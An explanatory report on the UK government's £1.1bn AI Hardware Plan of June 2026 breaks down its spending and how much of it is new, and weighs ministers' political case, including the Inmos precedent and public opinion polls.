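# The UK's £1.1bn AI Hardware Plan and sovereign compute strategy of June 2026

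## What did the UK announce at London Tech Week in June 2026?

The UK AI Hardware Plan, a British government policy paper published on 8 June 2026, sets out £1.1bn of measures to help firms in Britain design, test and sell chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). The largest item is a £750m supercomputer due in 2030. This includes £400m for specialised chips, many of which ministers hope British start-ups will supply. The plan came out on the first day of London Tech Week, an annual technology conference. Earlier that day Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had told the conference about a new strategy for "sovereign compute". Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI models, and it is sovereign when a country has some control over it, though people disagree about which kind of control counts.

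### The announcements of 8 and 9 June

Starmer opened the conference on Monday 8 June. In *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, Starmer (2026) announced "a new strategy" to develop sovereign compute capability but described it only briefly. The government would spend around £400m on specialist AI chips, enlarge its test facility for AI computing systems, and support start-ups through a "multi-billion pound infrastructure programme". He also spoke of AI tutors for 450,000 children on free school meals and an AI tool for people looking for work.

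The AI Hardware Plan followed later on the Monday. Liz Kendall, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, had promised such a plan about a month earlier. Her department (DSIT) wrote it, and she wrote the foreword. At a separate event in the Science Museum that day, Kendall also announced an "initial AI adoption package" of more than £200m to help businesses and workers use AI (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). This money is not part of the £1.1bn. At the conference, the Chancellor (the finance minister) announced one part of the hardware plan, a venture fund that the American investment firm Playground Global will lead.

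On Tuesday 9 June, Kendall presented the hardware plan at the conference. The same day, David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and justice minister, announced AI legal assistants for the criminal courts. According to the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the software will be trialled in controlled settings before any use in the Crown Court, which hears the most serious criminal cases in England and Wales.

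Companies and charities timed their own announcements for the same two days, and some reports mixed these with the government's. Tech.eu's *British startups to "scale here" and "stay here"* (2026) reports the two largest corporate pledges, £2bn over five years from the American chip maker AMD and £1.7bn from Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI. Both sums are private money outside the plan. Several lists of UK announcements also included the Homelessness Data Lab, which News in the Channel's *London Tech Week* (2026) identifies as a project of Prince William's Homewards programme with the software company Salesforce and the charity LandAid.

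### One plan under three names

Journalists could call the announcement a sovereign compute strategy, a £400m chip purchase or a £1.1bn AI Hardware Plan. The plan is the document, and the chip purchase is one item in it. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) places the £400m "within this £750m" supercomputer programme, which is part of the £1.1bn, so adding the £400m to the £1.1bn would count it twice.

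Early coverage made it easy to count the £400m twice. Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (Sandle, Tabahriti and Young, 2026) says the plan "builds on" Starmer's £400m, which suggests that the two sums are separate, but later correctly lists the £400m as part of the supercomputer's budget. DataCentreNews UK's *Starmer opens London Tech Week with AI investment push* (2026) describes the £400m as spending "under a national strategy". Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* uses all three labels and relates them correctly. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* also gets this right, describing the £400m in the supercomputer budget as "the same commitment" that Starmer had announced that day. The Next Web's *The UK just committed £1.3 billion to AI hardware, worker training* gives a fourth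 figure, £1.3bn, by adding the separate £200m for adoption to the hardware plan. This total counts nothing twice, but there is no single £1.3bn programme.

There appears to be no sovereign compute strategy document apart from the AI Hardware Plan. The plan never mentions a separate strategy, and neither did Kendall when she went through the government's AI policy the day after the plan was published. She said only, "Yesterday we published our new AI Hardware Plan" (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*). On 10 June the science minister sent the House of Commons committee that oversees business policy a list of what the government had done for technology firms over the year. The only compute measure listed for that week is the AI Hardware Plan (Vallance, 2026, *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*).

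The contents match too. Starmer's £400m is in the plan, his test facility is the plan's Scaling Inference Lab, and his infrastructure programme looks like the National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, which the government intends to use to buy cloud computing. The simplest reading is that Starmer meant the AI Hardware Plan, or part of it, when he referred to "a new strategy". The closest thing to an earlier strategy on the subject is the UK Compute Roadmap of July 2025. Narayan (2025), in *ICT*, pointed to that roadmap when answering for the department an October 2025 parliamentary question about the adequacy of Britain's sovereign compute.

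### Compute, chips and supercomputers

An AI model such as a chatbot is physically a very long list of numbers in a computer's memory. Training sets those numbers. Computers work through enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the model gets better at its task. In inference, a computer uses the finished model's numbers to answer each request. Training a large model is a huge job, but it ends, while inference continues for as long as people use the model and takes more computing power the more they use it.

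Training and inference both consist mostly of vast numbers of simple multiplications and additions, many of which do not depend on one another. An ordinary computer's main chip, the central processing unit (CPU), is good at working quickly through a varied list of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of similar calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but now run most AI on them. The American company Nvidia sells the majority of GPUs. A GPU can handle training, inference and many other tasks. An inference chip gives up some of that flexibility to run finished models faster or with less electricity. The first £150m of the £400m is for inference chips.

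The Sovereign AI Fund, a £500m government fund that takes stakes in British AI companies, also helps start-ups get compute time on public machines. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one GPU working for one hour, so the total equals roughly 7,600 GPUs running nonstop for a year.

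A supercomputer is a large number of processors in one place, connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on a single problem. Britain's public AI supercomputers form a shared pool called the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which approved researchers, small firms and public bodies can use for free. It includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and two machines in Cambridge, Dawn and Zenith. The plan's £750m machine would join them. It will be "heterogeneous", meaning it combines several kinds of chip and gives each the work it does best, whereas many AI supercomputers rely on one type of GPU.

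Another British supercomputer, the Next National Supercomputing Service at the University of Edinburgh, will also cost £750m, which has made the two easier to confuse. But the Edinburgh machine is for precise scientific modelling, of the climate or new materials, for example. The UK government's press release for the hardware plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, describes it as "in addition to" the £1.1bn.

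### How an AI chip comes to exist, and which steps Britain has

techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, divides the making of chips into design, fabrication and packaging. For a chip that is to end up in a supercomputer, two more things belong in the account: the ready-made blueprints that designers license at the start, and the installation at the end.

Making a chip starts with design. Engineers decide what the chip should do and how its parts should fit together, describe the circuits in specialised software, and run simulations to catch mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. The Council for Science and Technology (CST), a body of experts that advises the government, estimates that designing a chip takes about 100 people. CST's *Building a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry in the UK* (2025) compares the designer to an architect who produces detailed drawings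 and the manufacturer to the building firm.

Most chip designers license blueprints for standard parts from other companies and design the rest themselves. Arm, based in Cambridge, is the largest company licensing these blueprints, and almost every smartphone contains a processor that follows its designs. For most of its history Arm sold only blueprints, but it has now begun to produce its own chip, a CPU for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps).

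The finished design then goes to a factory, called a fab, or a foundry if it manufactures for other firms. The foundry makes masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuits layer by layer on to a thin disc of silicon, the wafer. Start-ups that only want to test a design can share a wafer, and its cost, with others. CST estimated that a leading-edge chip costs $50m to $100m to design and about $100m to manufacture, but that the factory costs about $20bn to build, compared with about $1.5bn for the entire AI Hardware Plan. Most chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD, therefore own no factories (they are "fabless") and send their designs to a foundry, most often the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

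A packaging firm cuts the printed wafer into separate chips and mounts each one in a casing with electrical connections. Packaging AI chips has become a difficult craft because designers now want several small chips inside one package, often with the memory right beside the processor. The packaged chips go on to circuit boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into data centre racks with cooling, power and cabling. Researchers can't use a new chip until somebody has also written the software that lets a model run on it.

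Britain is strong in chip design, the start of this chain. The UK government's *UK Semiconductor Sectoral Analysis* (2026), which the consultancy Perspective Economics produced for DSIT, counts 295 companies that specialise in semiconductors, the materials and devices from which chips are made. About 60% of them work mainly in research, design or licensing, and design brings in about 79% of the sector's £10.6bn revenue. A few very large firms account for most of that. The start-ups that matter most for the plan, such as Fractile and OLIX in London, are also design companies.

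How British this strength is depends on the measure. The Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm, which trades on Nasdaq in New York and, as CST noted in 2025, employs most of its staff outside the UK. Across the sector, companies headquartered abroad earn about half the revenue.

The UK also has factories, and about a third of the specialised firms are mainly in manufacturing, a category that includes makers of factory equipment. Their strengths are in areas other than AI processors. Several British plants and laboratories work with compound materials such as gallium nitride, which suit lasers, optical links and power electronics, while CPUs, GPUs and memory are almost all made of plain silicon. Some of this expertise could still be used in AI data centres. Oriole Networks, a spin-out from University College London, is working with AMD on a system that uses light to move data between chips.

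No factory in Britain makes leading-edge AI processors, and the plan contains no money to build one. The government aims to help designers reach foundries abroad, as CST had advised. When ministers speak of British chips in the new supercomputer, they mean chips designed in Britain and very likely made by a foreign foundry.

The table lists the plan's measures. In it, an "advance market commitment" means a binding promise to buy a product that is not yet on the market, provided it meets an agreed specification.

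| Measure | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-chip supercomputer | £750m | New machine for the AI Research Resource, due in 2030 |
| Specialised chips for it | £400m of the £750m | £150m advance market commitment for inference chips, then £250m for further hardware |
| AI hardware innovation | £120m | Grants and help with prototypes, including at least £20m for the Scaling Inference Lab, where firms test new hardware |
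| Hardware security research | £18m | Chips that are harder to attack |
| Skills | £80m, of which £45m is new | Student bursaries, doctoral training, work in schools |
| Playground Global venture fund | Up to £150m | Investment in UK hardware firms, with money from the state-owned British Business Bank |
| Sovereign AI Fund | Existing £500m fund | Stakes in AI companies, with priority for compute |
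| Semiconductor Catapult | No sum given | An existing technology centre turns its focus to AI hardware |
| Foundry network | No sum given | Routes from British designers to manufacturers |
| National Cloud Infrastructure Programme | No sum given for chips | Openings for British hardware in cloud computing |
| Export support | No sum given | Loans, guarantees and help with export licences |

Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). In July, both the prime minister and the department responsible for the plan changed. Ministers announced the first chip contracts on 6 December 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) gives their value as £146.8m and lists the suppliers as Fractile, OLIX and Lumai.

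## What is in the £1.1bn, and how much of it is new?

The AI Hardware Plan gives a total of "over £1.1 billion" but no table showing which measures make it up. Four measures add up to exactly £1.1bn: £750m for the supercomputer, £120m for hardware innovation, £80m for skills and up to £150m from the British Business Bank. An £18m hardware security research programme brings the total to £1.118bn, which would explain the word "over". The UK government's press release puts this programme in the notes at the end rather than in the main list.

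Two-thirds of the money is for the supercomputer. In July 2026 DSIT invited organisations to express interest in hosting it, and its *Expression of Interest* (2026) breaks down the budget: £150m for the advance market commitment, £250m for further specialised hardware, and £350m for equipment from established suppliers, the data centre and related infrastructure. The first two items make up the £400m for specialised chips, and all three add up to £750m. Counting the £400m twice would bring the plan to about £1.5bn. Reuters' headline figure of $1.5bn is simply the £1.1bn in dollars.

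The business magazine Raconteur put spending on buying or developing chips at £520m, which is the £400m plus the £120m for innovation. This subtotal is reasonable but slightly high, because at least £20m of the innovation money is for a test facility.

The £750m covers building the supercomputer. DSIT may provide more for running costs and a quantum computing module, so the machine could cost more than the plan suggests. Edinburgh's supercomputer is also estimated to cost £750m, but that figure covers both building and operating it, including contingency, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026).

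### "Public and private investment"

All five sums in the £1.1bn appear to be public money, since the British Business Bank is state-owned. The UK government's summary of the plan nevertheless describes the total as "targeted public and private investment". The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) used nearly the same words six months later.

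The phrase may refer to the Playground Global venture fund that the bank will support. Ministers hope the fund will attract private investment, but the government gives no figure for it. Any private money would therefore come on top of the £1.1bn.

The bank's £150m also differs from the rest because it is an investment in a fund that buys stakes in companies. The bank could get its money back with a profit if the companies do well, or lose it if they fail, whereas a bursary or a research grant is spent for good. The £150m is a maximum, and when the government announced it, the deal still depended on due diligence (checks on the fund and its managers) and legal negotiations. Without the bank, the plan comes to £968m, so the bank would have to invest at least £132m for the total to reach £1.1bn.

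### Which money had ministers already promised?

The government separated new money from old most clearly for skills. According to the press release, £45m of the £80m for skills is new, which leaves £35m of older money. The older money probably belongs to the existing semiconductor skills programme, whose budget rose to £48m. The government describes the other two skills items as new: £12m for a doctoral training centre and £20m for PhD students. Subtracting that £32m from the £45m leaves £13m, exactly enough to raise the programme's budget from £35m to £48m.

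At least £100m of the supercomputer's £750m budget was also not new, because the government had already announced an advance market commitment of £100m. It raised that commitment to £150m in June.

The rest of the £750m is harder to trace, and whether it was new matters most to the total. In the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years, ministers promised over £1bn to expand the AI Research Resource. In July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set a target of twenty times the capacity by 2030. Dedicated AI supercomputers would remain the core of the resource, alongside rented cloud computing, with some capacity reserved for novel chips. DSIT expected annual spending to pass £300m in 2029. The £750m machine closely fits this description because it is a dedicated AI supercomputer with novel chips, due in 2030.

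The promise was still in place shortly before the plan came out. DSIT (2026) repeated the figure of over £1bn in January. In April, six weeks before London Tech Week, Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that up to £2bn for public compute would pay for both the Edinburgh machine and the twentyfold expansion. DSIT wrote in its July call for hosts that the £750m would "continue the AIRR expansion programme". This is the closest official link between the supercomputer and the money from 2025.

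The figures are also consistent with the £750m being part of the "over £1 billion" promised in 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer* reports £36m for expanding the AIRR there. According to DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers, the department also planned to spend up to £250m, including VAT, on cloud computing for AIRR users by March 2030. Together with the £750m, these come to up to £1.036bn. If the £750m were extra, those two purchases would account for less than £300m of the 2025 promise, leaving the government with more than £700m to spend on the AIRR by 2030 and no obvious large project to spend it on.

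The most likely explanation is that ministers promised most or all of the £750m in 2025, and in June 2026 announced what they would buy with it. But the government does not appear to have said outright where the money comes from, and the press release describes it as "New £750 million for a national AI supercomputer". The matching sums could be a coincidence. The cloud figure is a ceiling set before any contract, and "over £1 billion" could cover a wide range.

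The money's purpose did change. In 2025 the roadmap reserved an unspecified portion of AIRR capacity for novel technology. By June 2026 the government had set aside £400m for specialised chips, compared with £100m in its earlier advance commitment. That could help a British chip start-up looking for its first large customer, even if the overall AIRR budget stayed the same.

The table separates what ministers had announced before June 2026 from what they had not.

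| Item | Sum in the plan | Already announced | New in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | £750m | £100m at least, probably most or all | £650m at most, probably little or none |
| British Business Bank investment | Up to £150m | None apparent | Up to £150m |
| Hardware innovation | £120m | None apparent | £120m |
| Skills | £80m | £35m | £45m |
| Hardware security | £18m | None apparent | £18m |
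| Total | Up to £1,118m | £135m to £785m | £333m to £983m |

The new money is probably near the bottom of that range, about a third of a billion pounds. Even this could be too high, because "new" here only means newly announced. Departments may have found the £120m or the £18m in existing budgets. The bank's investment may not have needed extra Treasury money either. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the bank was to get almost £3bn in increased funding from the 2025 Spending Review.

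### Designing, testing and securing new hardware

The £120m for innovation is meant to help companies through what the plan calls the "valley of death". A chip start-up needs money to make a prototype, but investors and customers often want to see a working one before they commit. The AI Hardware Innovation Programme will offer early-stage grants, joint research projects and help with prototyping. DSIT designed it with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, and the UK Semiconductor Centre, which supports the chip industry. The government also intends to improve companies' access to chip-design software.

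At least £20m of the £120m goes to the Scaling Inference Lab, leaving up to £100m for the programme. That would pay to design only one or two leading-edge chips, based on the Council for Science and Technology's estimate of design costs. The programme therefore makes more sense as early help for many companies than as funding for finished products. The government's stated aim is to take firms "from concept to validated prototype".

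The Scaling Inference Lab addresses the later problem of proving that a new component works in a complete computer. Large companies sell AI hardware as closed systems, so a start-up may have nowhere to demonstrate a promising new part. *The Scaling Inference Lab*, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the solution. ARIA, a public funder of ambitious research, set up the lab with £50m of its own money, which is separate from the £1.1bn.

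CommonAI, a community interest company, runs the lab and builds full racks of AI equipment. Each rack contains one unproven technology, such as a processor, a kind of memory or a network link. Users run AI models on the rack, and engineers compare its performance with that of products already on sale. Limiting each rack to one unproven technology makes it easier to tell what caused a good or bad result.

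The lab has four clusters, each with a technology partner:

- Quettaflop AI is working on pipeline parallelism, in which different chips handle successive stages of a model, much like an assembly line.
- Callosum is working on software that divides a job among different types of chip.
- Oriole Networks is testing optical switches that can change the connections between chips within nanoseconds.
- Lumai is testing processors that calculate with light.

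ARIA pays for assembling and testing the systems, and partners have to contribute matching money or technical work. In December 2026 the government raised its contribution to the lab's expansion from £20m to £25m.

The Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, a government-backed centre that helps companies turn research into products, will become the Semiconductor Catapult and concentrate on AI hardware. It will help companies fit their components into working systems and check them. The plan gives no extra sum for the change, so it is unclear whether the centre will have more money. Its work could overlap with the Scaling Inference Lab's, since both help firms test hardware as part of a larger system.

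The £18m security funding is for chips that are harder to attack, especially through their memory. The plan promotes a British technology called CHERI. Programs find their data using memory addresses. On most computers an address is just a number, and an attacker who exploits a programming mistake may be able to read or overwrite data elsewhere in memory. With CHERI, each address comes with limits on which part of the memory the program may use and what it may do there, and the processor blocks anything outside those limits.

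CHERI can stop whole classes of attack, including some that exploit mistakes nobody has found yet. But companies have to build it into their processors, and programmers generally have to recompile their software and sometimes change it. The £18m is meant to help move CHERI from research into commercial products. Part of the money will support a Secure Hardware Lab, which ministers announced in December. The engineering organisation lowRISC will run the lab.

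### Skills and the missing 10,400 workers

The government estimates that the semiconductor industry will be short of 10,400 workers by 2030. Specialised chip firms in the UK employed 16,350 people in 2024/25. The plan attributes the shortage to an ageing workforce, too few students on relevant courses, and graduates of those courses going into other industries. The estimate assumes that the industry grows by 7% a year, so the shortage could be worse if the plan helps new chip companies grow faster than that.

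Most of the skills money, £48m, goes to the existing semiconductor skills programme. The programme funds undergraduate bursaries in subjects such as electronic engineering and materials science, as well as teaching fellowships and work in schools. The number of bursaries rises from 300 in 2025–26 to 400 the next year and 500 the year after. If these go to different students each year, 1,200 people will have received one by 2028. The Cabinet Office counted 700 recipients by December 2026, which matches the total for the first two years.

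The £12m Centre for Doctoral Training in Chip Design will train researchers. A further £20m, through the TechFirst programme, will give 500 more PhD students extra funding and support worth an average of £40,000 each.

The bursaries and TechFirst places add up to about 1,700 students, or one-sixth of the shortfall. They will probably reduce it by less than that, because some of the students would have chosen the same subject without the money and some will take jobs outside the industry. A PhD student who starts in late 2026 may also not finish until 2030, and the schools programme will take even longer to produce engineers.

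Other measures could work faster. The government will review how apprenticeships and other training could supply more chip designers and verification engineers, who check designs for mistakes before manufacture. It also offers leading AI specialists from abroad fast-tracked visas and refunds of visa fees. Arm will advise on training through TechFirst. The plan sets no target for how many workers these measures should bring in.

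### Loans, export licences and cloud contracts

Several measures have no sum attached because the government is offering access to programmes it already runs. UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, can guarantee loans to chip companies that want to sell abroad. A bank provides the money, and the government covers some of the loss if the company can't repay. A start-up could use such a loan to expand production for a foreign order before the customer pays. UK Export Finance is also looking at ways to finance British hardware in data centres overseas.

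Some chip companies will need a government licence to export. The Export Control Joint Unit, which handles these licences, will advise start-ups on whether they need one and help them apply. The government says it will try to fit licences to companies' needs, but security rules still apply.

The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme could be worth more to chip companies than any of the grants. Public bodies need cloud computing for their own AI systems, and the government wants British hardware makers to have a chance to supply it. The programme is worth several billion pounds, so a tenth of it would exceed the £150m advance commitment. But the government has promised only "opportunities", with no minimum share for British chips. The plan also mentions defence as a possible customer but gives no sum.

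### Money outside the £1.1bn

The £1.1bn excludes the £500m Sovereign AI Fund, as well as the £200m adoption package and Edinburgh's supercomputer, which was already in the 2025 roadmap. The fund is easy to mistake for part of the total because the plan lists it among its investment measures. On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6bn in sovereign AI, with £500m through the fund and £1.1bn through the hardware plan (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

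The fund launched in April 2026, but its money also appears to date from the previous year. Pinsent Masons reported that the June 2025 Spending Review included the expansion of the AIRR and up to £500m for a Sovereign AI Unit. If the new supercomputer's £750m comes from the same settlement, ministers had promised about £1.25bn of the £1.6bn a year before the Lords heard about it.

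## How did Starmer and Kendall make the political case?

Starmer argued on 8 June that the public would accept AI only if people shared its benefits and were protected from its harms. The next day, Kendall argued that the state should put money behind the AI businesses Britain does best, and said an earlier Labour government had shown this could work.

### Starmer's "third path"

Starmer began with a soap factory in Warrington, in north-west England. It had been part of local life for over 130 years when Unilever closed it, and the site is now becoming an AI data centre. Starmer used it as an example of what AI could do for places that had lost their industries. He promised "new skilled jobs" there but did not say how many, and a data centre usually needs far fewer staff than a factory.

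He then set out three options for Britain. It could ignore AI and hope for the best. It could remove the guardrails and accept that some communities would fall behind, that wealth and power might be concentrated in fewer hands, and that children might be less safe online. Or it could take a "third path", in which the government backs British technology companies so that they "start here, scale here, and stay here" and makes sure the whole country gains from their success.

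The first two options are easy to reject. The published speech names nobody who supports either, although the government cut the party-political passages before publishing it. The third option involves harder choices, and Starmer said little about them. Ministers still have to decide how strict the rules should be, which companies to back and what those companies owe the public in return.

Starmer was clearer about the government's role. He said it had to be a regulator, "but it must be more than that". He wanted it also to be a partner to technology companies and to use its own purchasing to help them grow. His main example was the £400m for specialised chips. A government that regulates companies, invests in them and buys from them could have a conflict of interest. The speech mostly avoided this problem because the money was for British start-ups, while the toughest new demand was aimed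 at Apple and Google.

### Why a speech about AI turned to children's phones

Starmer said people needed to see benefits in their own communities "for any of it to carry consent". He described workers who feared for their jobs, parents who worried about their children, and people outside London who expected to get nothing from AI. He offered the workers training and promised the parents he would stop children sending and receiving nude images.

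Under the government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, phones and tablets would detect nudity and block it by default in every app and in the camera. Adults could unlock the device by proving their age. The rule would cover devices people already own as well as new ones. Apple had recently introduced age checks and switched on some protections for users it had not verified as adults, but these did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps. Ministers gave the companies three months to act. After that they would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for executives.

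The government wanted to act on the device because children often take the pictures themselves, sometimes after an adult has groomed or blackmailed them. In 2024, 91% of recorded online child sexual abuse reports included images that children had taken themselves.

This helped Starmer's argument by giving parents a concrete example of the government standing up to technology companies, though little of it has to do with computing power or even AI. He gave another example from earlier in the year, when the government confronted the makers of the chatbot Grok over sexually explicit AI images. Voters who believe ministers can control the industry may be more willing to let them spend public money on it.

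Jess Phillips's resignation as safeguarding minister in May was also a more immediate political reason. She claimed that Starmer had refused to bring in such a law because he was "worried about tech bosses". According to The Independent's *Social media ban latest* (2026), she said it had taken her a year to persuade him even to threaten legislation. Her account is hard to reconcile with his promise to act "quickly and firmly". Starmer's spokesman replied that asking the companies first could produce results sooner than legislating straight away.

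The government kept up the threat after Starmer left office. On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that Apple and Google had made "significant commitments" but that these did not match the scale of the problem. She promised a new law on devices and said the government would also require apps that children use to block nudity (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). If the companies solve the problem first, ministers will reconsider whether they need the law. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that child-safety groups supported the plan, while privacy experts warned about software scanning people's images. The government had answered this concern in June by saying that the device should do the blocking without collecting any data.

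### Kendall's Olympic model

Kendall put more weight on winning. She compared her approach to the way Britain funds Olympic sport. The British team finished 36th in the medal table in Atlanta in 1996 (Kendall said 1992) and second two decades later. In between, Britain adopted a "no compromise" policy that gave the most money to the sports with the best results. Kendall wanted to do the same in technology by concentrating on life sciences, AI hardware and new approaches to building AI models.

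Kendall called this "Brit boosting, Brit maxxing, modern industrial policy". "-Maxxing" is internet slang for pushing something as far as it will go. "London maxxing" was already a familiar slogan at the conference, according to City AM's *Liz Kendall hails 'Brit-maxxing' as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race*.

The Olympic comparison supports concentrating money, but it has weaknesses. British sport also received far more money after 1996, from the National Lottery, so concentration was only part of the change. Sports funders could look at past results, whereas Britain's new AI chip companies have little record. Foreign companies can also buy British chip designers, a risk that national sports teams don't face.

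Kendall based her economic case on a forecast that the world market for AI chips would reach $1 trillion a year in the early 2030s. She said that winning 5% of it would bring Britain $50bn (roughly £37bn). That is more than three times what the whole British semiconductor sector earns now. She didn't explain why 5% was a realistic share. She also argued that Britain needed more control over AI because five companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power.

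### Was Inmos a good precedent?

Kendall finished with Inmos, a chip company founded in 1978. She said James Callaghan's Labour government invested £50m in the risky start-up, which had its headquarters in Bristol and its factory in Newport, South Wales, and that the investment "sparked not just a company but an industry".

Public money seems to be the reason Inmos came to Britain. Iann Barron, one of its founders, recalled in *Inmos and the Transputer* that his American co-founder, Richard Petritz, had offered to put part of the company in the UK if Barron could raise the money there. Barron got it from the National Enterprise Board, a state body that invested in businesses.

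But Callaghan's government provided only the first £25m. Margaret Thatcher was prime minister by the time Inmos needed the second £25m, and her Conservative ministers took months to decide. The industry secretary, Keith Joseph, told MPs on 1 July that private investors had so far declined to invest, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament. Inmos had also spent most of its public money in Colorado Springs, because the Labour government had not required it to build its first plant in Britain. Later that month Joseph approved the £25m so that Inmos could build a factory in South Wales, the Newport factory in Kendall's story, according to a written answer in Hansard (1980).

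Inmos made memory chips and the transputer, a processor designed to work with many others on the same problem. It had technical successes but made a net loss of £13.8m in 1983, according to Hansard (1984). In July 1984 the government agreed to sell its 76% stake for £95m to Thorn EMI, a British group that owned the Beatles' record company. Hansard (1992) puts the taxpayers' profit at £29.6m on shares worth £65.9m, before allowing for the high inflation of those years.

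The sale was less good for Inmos. The Chip Letter's *Inmos and the Transputer* (2023) quotes Barron's complaint that all the proceeds went to the Treasury, leaving Inmos with "no cash to do anything". Thorn EMI knew little about chips and sold Inmos in 1989 to SGS-Thomson, which was half owned by a French group and half by the Italian state's holding company. SGS-Thomson tried to revive the transputer, but the next version never reached production. The Inmos name disappeared in 1994.

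During the 1984 sale, Labour's Peter Shore raised the risk of a foreign takeover, asking why the government had not kept a golden share, which would have let it block a later sale abroad. Norman Tebbit, the trade and industry secretary, replied that the best protection was "the success of the company" (Hansard, 1984), but the company was foreign-owned five years later.

Kendall's claim about the engineers was better supported. *Chips with everything* (Marston, Shanmugalingam and Westlake, 2010) studied the chip industry around Bristol and Bath, which by then had about 50 companies and 5,000 employees. It called Inmos a "critical training ground" for the area's engineers. It also credited local universities, the large Swindon electronics company Plessey, and the American company Fairchild, which opened a design office in Bristol in 1972, six years before Inmos existed.

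Simon Knowles is the clearest link to AI. He worked on the transputer and later co-founded Graphcore, a Bristol company that designs AI processors, according to the Bessemer Society's *Engineers House, Bristol* (2019). Several of the region's best-known chip companies ended up with foreign owners, as Inmos did. TechSPARK, a technology network in the west of England, describes how the founders of Element 14 sold it to the American company Broadcom, then started Icera, which Nvidia bought. Some of them moved on to Graphcore, which SoftBank bought in 2024. The Newport factory is still there, but the American company Vishay now owns it.

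Kendall's claim that a team of former Inmos staff "went on to help build" Arm is weaker. Some may have joined Arm, but its processor design came from Acorn Computers in Cambridge, a separate company founded in the same year as Inmos.

Inmos is therefore good evidence that public investment can build skills that stay in a region for decades, but poor evidence that it keeps companies British, which ministers also promised. Inmos depended entirely on the taxpayer in its early years, while Fractile and OLIX had each just raised $220m from investors. They have less need for the government to take the first risk, and ministers may have less influence over where they go next.

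### How opponents, commentators and the public responded

Starmer was in a weak position when he spoke. Labour had done badly in May's local elections and scores of its MPs had called for him to resign, according to PBS's *Starmer plans to take on rival Burnham*. He announced his resignation two weeks after the speech, once his rival Andy Burnham had won a seat in Parliament.

Opposition politicians criticised the ultimatum about children's phones. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, called it "an idea without a proper plan" and wanted to keep under-16s off social media altogether. Daisy Cooper, deputy leader of the Liberal Democrats, said it was "desperately sad" that Starmer had waited almost two years and then acted during a leadership challenge. David Maddox, The Independent's political editor, thought it "too little too late" and wondered whether Starmer would still be prime minister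 when the three months were up, which he was not. Phillips and the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the move.

Commentators at the conference disagreed about the wider message. Shaw (2026), in *London Tech Week day one*, praised Starmer's speech as a vision of "inclusive growth". The more sceptical *Is Britain Really an AI Superpower* (2026) compared the opening half-day to a "carefully choreographed campaign" to persuade Britain that it was an AI nation.

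The public needed persuading. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 poll of 2,000 UK adults, only 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed. Most respondents (65%) expected the economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% thought people would share them fairly. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

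Earlier polls had found similar doubts. *What the UK thinks about AI* reported a 2025 survey by the Tony Blair Institute and the pollster Ipsos, in which 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. In December 2025, YouGov found that only 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

Starmer had therefore identified a real problem, and his promise to combine growth with protection matched what many people wanted. There is little sign that the speeches improved public attitudes to AI. Pollsters began surveying 2,055 adults for Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI*, four days after Starmer spoke, and the researchers concluded that attitudes had become more negative over the past three years. Only 29% felt positive about AI, compared with 51% for wind turbines and 63% for the NHS, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI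 use*. The survey wasn't designed to measure the effect of the speeches, and many respondents may never have heard of them.

Devlin and her colleagues also had a different idea of consent from Starmer's. He thought people would consent to AI if they saw it improve their communities. Devlin argued that people need to be able to choose, but most people in the survey thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. New jobs in Warrington would not make AI easier to avoid, and Kendall had told her audience that the choice "isn't between having AI or not".

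## What would sovereign compute give Britain control over?

Computers under British control would let Britain decide who uses them and for what, but would give it no say over the American AI models that many British organisations depend on. Four days after ministers published the hardware plan, a US government order led the American company Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

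### Six tests of control

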